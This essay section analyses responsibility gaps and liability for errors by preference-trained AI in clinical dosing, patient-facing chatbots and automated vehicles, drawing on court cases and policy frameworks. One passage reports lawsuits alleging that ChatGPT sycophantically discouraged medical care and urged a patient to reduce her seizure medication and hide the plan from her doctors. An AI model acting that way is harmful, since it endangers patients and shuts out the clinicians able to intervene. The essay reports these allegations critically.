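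Small risks can also add up. Suppose any single decision that adds more than 2 overdoses per 10,000 patients is unreasonable. If five teams each make a choice that adds 1, every choice meets the standard, but together they add 5. The sceptics have a good answer if all five teams work for one company, because whoever approves the release should consider the total risk. Their answer is weaker if a model developer, a data supplier, a software company and two hospital departments each make one of the choices. Perhaps none of them has the information to calculate the total, or a clear duty to do so. A real culpability gap therefore seems more likely between organisations than within one, and assigning that duty in advance could prevent it.

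### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be worth having. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and the person who chooses may suffer guilt and blame whatever they do. Letting a machine decide could relieve people of that burden.

Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who need it equally. The doctor who chooses between them may spend years thinking about the patient who died. If a model chooses instead, the doctor may find it easier to keep working, and the family may be less likely to hate her. These are real benefits, and it isn't obvious that anyone gains from having an exhausted doctor bear the guilt.

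However, a preference-trained model doesn't remove people from the choice. Raters may have compared descriptions of similar patients months earlier, and the developers decided how to use their answers. A rater who never meets the patients may find the choice less painful but may also take it less seriously. The hospital can protect its doctor from guilt without hiding these decisions, for example by publishing the rule for allocating beds and taking responsibility for it.

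Danaher's argument also applies to only a few of the errors that matter here. An overdose isn't a tragic choice, because a better dose was available. Even in tragic cases, people may not accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's earlier warning that people who can't find someone to blame can end up looking for a scapegoat. If the doctor who signed the form becomes that scapegoat, using the machine hasn't relieved her of blame.

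Nyholm and Lang accept that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps, but propose that people involved in healthcare fill them by voluntarily taking on some moral responsibility for harms for which they aren't strictly to blame. A hospital could promise in advance to explain any serious error and look after the patient. The proposal needs some protection against pressure, since a junior doctor who "volunteers" because her employer expects it would become another crumple zone. Companies that profit from a system also have a reason not to volunteer.

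### A patient harmed without carelessness

To test these views, suppose three pharmacists use complete patient records to compare a model's answers about antibiotics. They rightly prefer answers that recommend prompt treatment. The company tests the model on 30,000 random cases and several hundred difficult ones that specialists wrote, finds no serious problem and releases it.

Before this training, the model occasionally mentioned a danger to people with two particular conditions. A few old case reports describe the danger, but it isn't in any guideline. The warning became rarer during training because brief, direct answers usually won the comparisons. Only 1 in 200,000 people has both conditions, and none of the answers the pharmacists saw concerned such a patient. The random tests had only a 14% chance of including one.

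A doctor reads her patient's chart carefully, checks the dose and accepts the recommendation. The patient has both conditions and loses his hearing.

Matthias would see a responsibility gap, because nobody knew about the danger or had enough control to prevent this outcome. The sceptics would call it an accident. They agree with Matthias that nobody deserves blame and disagree only about whether that leaves a gap.

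For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, other questions remain open even when nobody is to blame. The doctor can explain why she accepted the recommendation. If the company kept the earlier version of the model, it can compare the two versions and discover that training made the warning rarer. If the company refused to look, it would fail to be accountable, even though nobody was at fault when the patient took the drug. The company's active responsibility also changes once it learns of the injury, so if it does nothing, a second patient's hearing loss from the same cause won't be an accident.

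Elish's examples suggest that the doctor may be blamed anyway, particularly if reporters learn her name before anyone has examined the training. Danaher's argument gives little reason to welcome a gap here, because the doctor faced no tragic choice that the model could have spared her. Nyholm and Lang would want the company, the hospital or both to accept some responsibility even without being at fault.

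The sceptics seem right about blame in this case. It would be unfair to condemn the pharmacists, the testers or the doctor for missing something a reasonable person in their position would have missed. But the patient still has a claim to an explanation, and future patients have a claim to a corrected model.

### When a model supplied the labels

The company would be no more to blame for the patient's hearing loss if another language model had supplied the preference labels instead of the pharmacists, as long as that model was equally accurate and the company had checked its accuracy just as thoroughly.

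In practice, the company would find it harder to show that its process was sound. If three pharmacists each have a 10% chance of missing a danger, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 1 time in 1,000. Asking one model three times gives much less protection if it misses the same dangers each time. If the model also has a 10% error rate, all three of its labels could be wrong as often as 1 time in 10. Using the same model to grade the final tests could hide the error again.

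The division of responsibility would also change if the labelling had been careless. According to Coyne, experts who supply evidence take on some responsibility for their mistakes. A labelling model can't deserve blame, so the people who chose it and checked its work would have to answer for the labels. If the model came from another company, the people who trained it might bear some responsibility too, and the patient's lawyer would then have another set of records to find.

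Matthias would probably regard AI feedback as a further loss of control. He makes a similar point about programs that write other programs, where machine-generated code comes between the programmer and the product. But the company chose to give up that control, perhaps because AI labels cost less. It can still explain why it trusted the model and how it checked the labels.

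## Who answers for errors in medicine

In a negligence claim over a medical error, the patient has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell short of it, and injured him as a result. The court doesn't have to decide who was most to blame. The man who bled after a dosing model recommended too much blood thinner has up to five possible defendants: his doctor, the hospital, the vendor that sold the software, the company that trained the model inside it, and the firm that supplied the raters. The further down that list a defendant is, the less law there is to support a claim against them.

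Few cases or rules deal directly with AI errors in medicine. In Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, an American malpractice insurer, says that no documented US malpractice case had AI at its centre. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey that found liability standards for AI errors in only four countries in its European region. Lawyers therefore have to reason mostly from older rules about doctors, drugs and devices.

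### The doctor's standard of care

Doctors owe their patients the care that a reasonable doctor in the same field would provide. American courts traditionally judged this care by custom, meaning what most such doctors did. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a summary that relies less on custom. Medical Economics explains that the institute invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even where common practice falls short of them.

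If custom decides, a doctor who uses no AI dosing software is fairly safe from liability as long as most colleagues don't use it either. If evidence counts, a few good trials showing that the software prevents bleeds could make her look careless much sooner. David Simon, a law professor, expects AI to change the standard gradually, in some subspecialties before others. Small practices have reason to worry about being judged against hospitals that can afford more.

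In the blood thinner case, the model hardly changes the doctor's duty, because a reasonable doctor reads the kidney results before prescribing the drug. She has a better defence if she couldn't have discovered the error. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an example from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, in which a tool makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results and the doctor may be unable to verify it. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the tool at all, which depends partly on what the hospital and vendor had told her about it.

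Doctors must also look for problems before anyone complains. The AMA notes that a federal anti-discrimination rule requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, a requirement the AMA opposed. A doctor may notice that a tool keeps underestimating pain in one group of patients, but she can't check whether the raters undervalued those patients' complaints.

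A contract with a vendor can't stop a patient from suing the doctor, so the doctor's most direct protection is her insurance policy. The Doctors Company, an insurer, says it has no exclusion for AI. Some other insurers have added terms for practices that depend heavily on AI, often limiting coverage to uses approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US. If a doctor with such a policy checks a dose with a general chatbot and the dose is wrong, her insurance might not cover the error.

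### The risk of following or rejecting advice

Srivastava thinks doctors could look negligent for not using AI and careless for relying on it too heavily. The Medical Protection Society, a British organisation that defends doctors, describes a similar problem in a June 2026 paper quoted in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026). It says clinicians who reject appropriate AI advice could face a negligence claim, while those who follow bad advice could become the "liability sink".

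| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was sound | She has a good defence if the patient does badly | A lawyer can point to the advice she ignored |
| The advice was wrong | A lawyer can argue that she should have noticed | She prevents the error, so nobody sues over it |

A doctor who uses her own judgment isn't obviously safer in court than one who accepts everything a model recommends. If a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, a doctor who accepts them all has made 50 decisions that a lawyer could attack. A more sceptical colleague rejects 100, including 30 of the wrong ones. She has still accepted 20 bad recommendations and has turned down 70 good ones, so a lawyer could attack 90 of her decisions, though most of the 70 rejections may hurt nobody.

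Jurors may add to the pressure on doctors to follow AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults different versions of a story in which an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants were more lenient if the doctor had accepted advice to give the standard dose than if she had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose didn't protect her in the same way, even though she then gave the standard dose.

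*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. In both experiments, people judged written summaries, without the expert witnesses and long discussions of a real trial, so the size of these effects in court is unknown. Simon expects jurors to distrust machine-generated diagnoses, at least for now, but that distrust may not help a doctor who overruled a machine that turned out to be right.

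Fear of a lawsuit could also affect training. If doctors accept recommendations because rejecting them looks risky, a company that learns from acceptances will mistake legal caution for clinical agreement. Medical Economics advises doctors to write down why they disagree with a suggestion. Such a note would help in court and give developers the reason for an override, which Singh and colleagues' software has to infer. Becker's Hospital Review suggests that clinicians also document when they rely on AI advice, so that rejecting it doesn't mean extra paperwork.

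### Hospitals and their contracts

A hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence, but it also has its own duties. Medical Economics lists validating the tool, training staff, arranging patient consent and auditing the results. If a hospital installed the dosing software without connecting it to the laboratory records, the patient could sue over that decision even if the doctor had acted reasonably.

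California has made some of these duties explicit. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a new state law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. In *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude that hospitals and clinics, not just developers, will answer for how AI behaves at the bedside. Under such a rule, a hospital that disciplined doctors for overriding the software too often would create evidence that it had failed to protect their independent judgment.

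Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how systems perform, because opaque software makes flaws hard to identify. That is reasonable for flaws that come from training, which hospitals can't inspect. But hospitals have the patient records, and a vendor may never learn that a patient bled two days after its software recommended a dose, so monitoring probably has to involve both.

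Contracts often decide who eventually pays, through indemnity clauses in which one party promises to cover another's legal costs. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and attributes 60% of the fault to the vendor and 40% to the hospital. Ordinarily the vendor would pay $600,000. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the vendor for such claims, the hospital would pay the full $1 million. The patient would receive the same amount, but the vendor, which could correct the model, would lose most of its financial reason to do so.

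### The HeartWise ruling

The closest case to a precedent on medical software is a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court ruling on a wrongful death claim involving HeartWise, whose screening tool looked for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the software company was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

A licence between a software company and a clinic can't waive a patient's claims, because the patient doesn't sign it. It can still be evidence of who undertook to make the medical decision. If the company promised only to supply information, a court may conclude that only the doctor had a duty to diagnose the patient.

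Almost any vendor of decision support could write the same clause. If courts elsewhere accepted it whenever a doctor was involved, a case might end before the company had to say how it trained its model or whether it tested for missing warnings. This resembles Elish's example of the autopilot that works correctly by definition as long as it hands control back in time.

Courts in other states don't have to follow this reasoning, and it should carry less weight where the doctor had no realistic chance to check the output. If a model reads a scan for patterns that no human can see, a clause stating that the doctor decides doesn't describe what happens. The clause is even weaker if the company advertises to hospitals that doctors can rely on the software.

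The ruling also shows why claims about the number of AI cases need some care. Srivastava made her statement two years after the ruling, and she may not count HeartWise's tool as AI or a claim against a software company as malpractice.

### Why product claims are hard

Patients can bring a different kind of claim against the maker of a defective product. Depending on the country and the type of defect, they may not have to prove carelessness. Medical Economics gives the example of Philips, which recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because of crumbling foam. Doctors had recommended the machines, but liability ultimately rested with the manufacturer.

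It is not always clear whether software counts as a product. The Medical Protection Society says it doesn't under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 in England and Wales. Phillips reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, takes a similar view but thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge. By that logic, a patient could bring a product claim over dosing software in an infusion pump but not over the same software on a hospital computer. The law isn't settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it. European legislators are already extending product liability to AI.

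American claims face further obstacles. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. A line in the manual about checking kidney function may be enough, even if doctors are more likely to forget it because the model's answers sound confident. Manufacturers can also argue that federal authorisation of a device blocks some claims under state law. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered this defence for a device that didn't involve AI but was authorised through a route that many AI devices use.

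Many states also expect a patient who alleges a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. For a preference-trained model, the alternative might be a version whose reward penalised leaving out kidney warnings. This argument is promising because the company could have built such a version at modest cost. But the patient needs expert help and the company's internal records to make the argument.

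Experts disagree about how much liability the companies face. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms and society, told Bettelheim that courts around the US are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Sara Gerke, a law professor, says liability still falls on doctors and hospitals. For medicine, Gerke's view fits the available evidence better, since HeartWise won its case. It also matches the expectations of the 18 American and European surgeons in her team's focus groups. They mostly accepted that final responsibility was theirs, and doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect.

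### Model developers and feedback contractors

Many vendors build on a model that another company trained. American product law treats the supplier of a part more leniently than the maker of the finished product. The supplier is generally liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in fitting the part into a product and this made the product defective.

In the blood thinner case, the developer could say it sold a general language model and the vendor chose to use it for doses. The vendor could reply that the model learned to give short, firm answers from the developer's raters. Both could be right. A court would want to know whether the developer had promoted its model for clinical use, and whether the vendor had tested it on patients with poor kidney function before selling it.

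Hospitals now negotiate directly with some model developers. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Agents carry out tasks themselves instead of only making recommendations. Anderson says health care providers remain the liable party in most states, and that hospitals worry about agents injuring patients and exposing their private data.

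The firm that supplies raters owes its main duties to the developer that pays it. A patient would have to persuade a court that the firm also owed care to strangers who might later use a product based on its labels. The claim would be less far-fetched against a firm that advertises specialist doctors for medical work than against one offering general crowdworkers, because the first firm could more easily foresee injury to patients. Even then, the patient would have to link his injury to particular labels, which training had mixed with thousands of others.

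An individual doctor who rates answers has further protection, because malpractice duties normally arise from a doctor-patient relationship and a rater has no patient. She could still be answerable to the contractor for careless work. The contractor's agreement with the developer might also let the developer recover money for poor labels, so the contractor could pay for an error even if the patient never sues it. Few malpractice claims have involved AI at all, so a successful suit against a feedback contractor seems a long way off.

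### Which software the FDA treats as a device

The FDA reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, but a good deal of clinical AI isn't legally a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
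- it supports a health professional's decisions about care
- it lets that professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

A model that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs fails the image condition, so it is a device. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* says that many autonomous tools that interpret images, laboratory data or heart rhythms may need FDA clearance. A dosing model that reads a patient's chart and cites the relevant guideline might be exempt. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions, saying it generally wouldn't enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

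Preference training makes it hard to assess whether a model meets the condition that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. The doctor can compare the dose with the guideline and kidney results that the dosing model shows her. But the model may have left out a warning because raters liked answers without caveats, and it can't show her that.

Software outside the definition receives no FDA review, but its makers and users can still be liable. The FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, as DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, points out, so clearance of a tool doesn't determine whether a doctor used it properly. For devices that change over time, the FDA lets companies submit a plan describing future modifications and how they will test them. A company that wanted to retrain a cleared device on doctors' overrides could describe the process in that plan, which would leave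 a useful record if a later version caused harm.

The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That is a reasonable objection to treating a scheduling assistant like a dosing model, but it is less persuasive for preference-trained systems that advise on treatment, because their errors may be too rare to find in tests before release.

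### What doctors' organisations want

The AMA published two frameworks in October 2026. The one released on 13 October covers agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it bases each party's accountability on their authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The framework isn't binding. In the blood thinner case, it would plausibly divide accountability between the doctor, who could read the kidney results, and the developer, who could have tested for missing warnings.

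The other framework, released later in October, concerns liability. The AMA presents it as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) explains that the framework gives doctors, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

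The AMA went further on 9 November, adopting a policy to seek laws that protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim adds that the AMA also wants to protect doctors when a tool they used as intended injures a patient. Vendors would be liable for defective products, and organisations that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the errors it causes. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

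The policy addresses the bind that Srivastava and the Medical Protection Society describe, but it depends heavily on the phrase "as intended". The vendor usually writes the intended use. If the instructions require the doctor to verify every dose, a doctor who skips one isn't using the product as intended and loses the protection. If the instructions don't mention verification, the protection might cover a doctor who ignored the kidney results in front of her. Neither result follows the October principle that accountability should depend on control and knowledge.

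Patients could also go uncompensated if legislators protected doctors before making product liability claims easier. In a state that followed the reasoning in HeartWise, the doctor could say that she had used the software as intended, and the company could say that its licence left the decision to the doctor. Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve this, because an insurer pays only if its customer is liable. A safer law would shield the doctor only to the extent that someone else was liable for the error.

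In Britain, the Medical Protection Society wants legislators to reform the law and points to the gap in product liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees an advantage in ordinary negligence, which lets a court consider who owed a duty, what standard applied and what caused the harm in each case. That flexibility suits cases with many contributors, but it is expensive for the patient, who has to investigate each of them.

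The AMA has an interest in limiting its members' liability, and in 2025 it told the federal government that it supports such limits for AI errors. Its argument about control could still be right. The AMA has also proposed billing codes that, according to National Law Review, would let hospitals seek payment for analyses that algorithms produce without a doctor's involvement at the point of care. The case for treating a doctor as the obvious defendant weakens as hospitals use more of these services.

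### Advice given straight to patients

When someone asks a chatbot a medical question at home, no clinician reviews the answer, so the defence that worked for HeartWise, that a doctor made the final decision, isn't available. Such use is common. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults have used AI for questions about physical health.

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes two recent suits against OpenAI over medical advice. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeing a doctor and misinformed him about symptoms that included repeated dizziness. He says this led to a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

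The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce the medication that controlled her seizures, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms. She died in February 2026 of complications associated with epilepsy. OpenAI called the situation "heartbreaking". It said the case involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. It also says ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical care.

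No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The conduct they describe resembles the sycophancy researchers have measured, but that research can't establish what caused either person's illness. If the Wan family's account is accurate, hiding the plan also prevented the people best placed to stop it from intervening.

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT doesn't replace a doctor may count as a warning, but it doesn't settle whether the design was reasonable. A company that knows many people ask its product about symptoms can foresee that some will act on the answers. The point about newer models helps OpenAI's reputation more than its legal position. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove the earlier product was defective, but they may allow this evidence if the company denies that a safer design was feasible.

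Much may depend on whether courts treat ChatGPT as a product or as an interactive service that provides information. Business Standard reports that a growing number of suits raise this question. If ChatGPT is a product, the families can argue that training it to please users made its design defective. If it is a service, they will probably have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, so what the company tested and knew before release would matter more.

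### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

The company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah. Anderson told Tanner that Doctronic has malpractice insurance and that the state was considering shared liability. He thinks this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept part of the responsibility, particularly for systems that act with some independence.

Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to receive compensation. It could also encourage safer design if the insurer charges less for a system that refuses to renew a drug without recent kidney results. But knowing that a policy exists isn't enough to know which errors it covers or how much it pays. Other companies may also not buy insurance voluntarily if a licence clause protects them more cheaply.

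Some doctors object to the arrangement itself. In a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March, the sponsors cite Doctronic and ask for model legislation to prevent AI from replacing doctors in prescribing. Such a law would keep a doctor responsible for every renewal, but its effect on patient safety would depend on how much time the doctor had to check each one.

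## Who answers for errors on the road

After a crash, lawyers usually begin with the driver. Automation makes that harder, because the person in the front seat may be driving, supervising, waiting to take over or just travelling. But victims can sue the maker over a defective design as well as the driver for carelessness. This gives them an advantage over patients, because it is often unclear whether medical software is legally a product. A car plainly is one, and The National Law Review reports that American courts increasingly treat the driving system as one too, like brakes or airbags.

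### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a modified Volvo hit and killed her. Uber was testing its driving system in the car, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* says that the system tracked Herzberg without classifying her as a risk. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console.

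Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to documents described by Fortune (2019). The software also delayed braking for one second after detecting a sudden hazard, because engineers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 18 metres in that second. A rater who prefers smooth braking can push a system towards the same trade-off, but here engineers programmed it directly.

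The NTSB identifies causes but doesn't decide liability. Laing, reporting for The Detroit News, quotes its finding that the probable cause of an Uber test vehicle's collision with a pedestrian was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the environment" because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also faults Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about their complacency, and criticises Arizona's oversight of testing.

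An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury decided the company's share of the fault.

The operator was partly a moral crumple zone, since she alone faced punishment for a failure that others had made more likely. But she deserved some blame, because her job was to watch the road and she could have braked.

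### Tesla's share in *Benavides*

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so he was supposed to watch the road. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

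In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, and the first two awards are Tesla's third of that amount. Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes, so the total mostly reflects the jury's opinion of Tesla's conduct rather than its share of the blame.

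Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November the company was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash. Tesla has also said that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The victims' side replies that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

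Both explanations could be true. Victor and colleagues found on their test track that drivers who trust a reliable system sometimes fail to act even when they are looking at an obstacle. A company that encourages too much trust can foresee this. But McGee wasn't looking, which helps explain why the jury gave him twice Tesla's share of the blame.

The appeal could affect other carmakers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief from business groups arguing that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court agrees with them, it will be harder for victims to argue that a car needed a better system for checking the driver's attention. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages (Electrek's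 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages. If it counted the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the punitive award could stand.

The Arizona prosecutor was considering whether Uber had committed a crime, which requires much stronger proof than a civil claim. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, a jury might well have assigned Uber a share of the blame too. The two crashes therefore don't show that American law became tougher on companies between 2018 and 2025.

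A bill before Congress, the Know Before You Drive Act, addresses the dispute over what McGee believed. It would prohibit claims that lead reasonable people to think a driver-assistance feature can drive by itself (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026*, 2026). It would also require sellers to tell buyers what the feature can do.

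### Cars that may hand control back

The National Law Review notes that when a Level 3 feature prompts the driver to take over, both the maker and the driver may face claims if the prompt comes too late or the driver doesn't respond. It adds that some carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 because of this risk.

Preference training could shift the risk without anyone intending it. Suppose customers complain that their car asks them to take over too early and too often. The company trains the next version on these complaints, and the warning shrinks from 10 seconds to 5. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, the median driver who had been reading needed 6.1 seconds to take over. The situation wasn't urgent, but even allowing for that, a 5-second warning would be too short for many drivers. A driver who crashes in the sixth second has used the feature as the company allowed, so most of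 the blame belongs with whoever approved the shorter warning.

German law lets the driver of such a car look away but requires them to take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when the need is obvious. The car's keeper, usually its owner, has to compensate the victim up to a fixed limit even if nobody was careless, and the keeper's insurer pays, so the victim doesn't have to wait for a court to decide whether the driver was slow.

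Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the driver, or "user-in-charge", generally can't be guilty of an offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding, while an approved feature is driving. The company behind the feature, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to a regulator for how the car drives. Drivers lose their protection if they don't take over within the time allowed after a request to do so, so the length of the warning can determine whether a driver has committed a crime.

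The 2024 Act isn't fully in force. The government plans to complete the regulations in late 2027, according to *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold. In June 2026 the government published draft safety principles that would require self-driving cars to drive at least as well as a competent human.

### Cars with no driver

An empty driver's seat causes trouble even for routine policing. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that San Francisco's police rules say officers can't use the normal procedure for traffic citations on a driverless car, because it assumes a driver is there to receive the papers. Legislators have dealt with such cars in different ways, and not all of their rules help an injured person:

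| Rule | Who answers | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 Act | The car's insurer | Compensate the victim without proof of carelessness |
| Britain, 2024 Act | The authorised self-driving entity | Answer to a regulator for how the car drives |
| California, from July 2026 | The manufacturer or operator | Pass police notices of violations to the state |
| Texas | The owner or permit holder | Answer for traffic violations |
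| Germany | The car's keeper | Compensate the victim without proof of carelessness, and provide a technical supervisor |

California's police can now issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The manufacturer has to send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone was at risk of injury. According to Centrum.cz, the department can respond by restricting where the company's cars go or suspending its permit, though the notice itself is neither a fine nor a finding of guilt.

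This suits errors that come from training. A $500 fine for passing a school bus would mean little to a large company, but losing access to a city would give it a strong reason to correct the model. The notices are also useful because the cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so ten violations by ten cars can reveal one fault.

Texas makes the owner or permit holder legally responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving. In the Austin school bus case, that appears to mean the company, not the remote agent who gave the wrong answer. Neither state's rule determines who compensates an injured child, so the family would have to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

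Germany requires someone to oversee each driverless car, usually from a distance. This "technical supervisor" doesn't have to watch continuously but must be able to switch the car off and to approve a manoeuvre when the car can't continue by itself. A supervisor who approved the wrong manoeuvre could easily get the blame. The car's keeper must compensate the victim, which reduces that risk because the victim doesn't need to prove the supervisor did anything wrong.

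Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist at dusk, partly because the people who rated its driving during training preferred smooth braking. In Britain, she has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, and that it was insured and on a public road. She doesn't have to prove anything about its training. The insurer pays her, but less if she was partly at fault, perhaps for riding without lights. It can then try to recover the money from the carmaker or anyone else responsible, and it has more money and expertise than she does for a dispute about training. In California or Texas, she would have to start the dispute about training herself.

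The choice between these systems matters even if driverless cars are safer overall. Centrum.cz cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If a good average safety record were a complete defence, the victims of those 32 crashes would get nothing from Waymo, even if a careful driver would easily have avoided the crash.

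Some scholars propose judging each manoeuvre by the standard of a "reasonable computer driver", and others favour strict liability, which would make companies pay damages however careful they were. According to the National Law Review, some court rulings have imposed strict liability, but no legislature has adopted either approach. Judging each manoeuvre would hold a company responsible for passing the school bus, even if its cars drive well on average. But the victim would still have to prove what a reasonable system would have done, so the British rule serves her better.

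People harmed by a driverless car that never touches them have a harder case to prove everywhere. On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to the scene of a shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to take another route. A patient would have to prove that such a delay worsened the outcome, which may be impossible if the injuries were already severe.

### London's safety drivers

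Uber and Wayve started a taxi service in London on 3 September 2026. Wayve's software drives the cars, and a licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene.

The safety driver may make it harder for an injured person to get compensation. Under the 2018 Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The law firm Anthony Gold argues in an article that a safety driver's presence would appear to rule out the insurer-first route, although this depends on the driver's duties and not just on where they sit. This reading seems right if the London drivers have to watch the road throughout, as their role suggests, but it is one law firm's opinion, not a court ruling.

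Losing this route would make little difference in many crashes. If the safety driver looked at a phone for 10 seconds before hitting a cyclist, carelessness would be easy to prove. The driver's employer would ordinarily be liable, and motor insurance should cover the claim.

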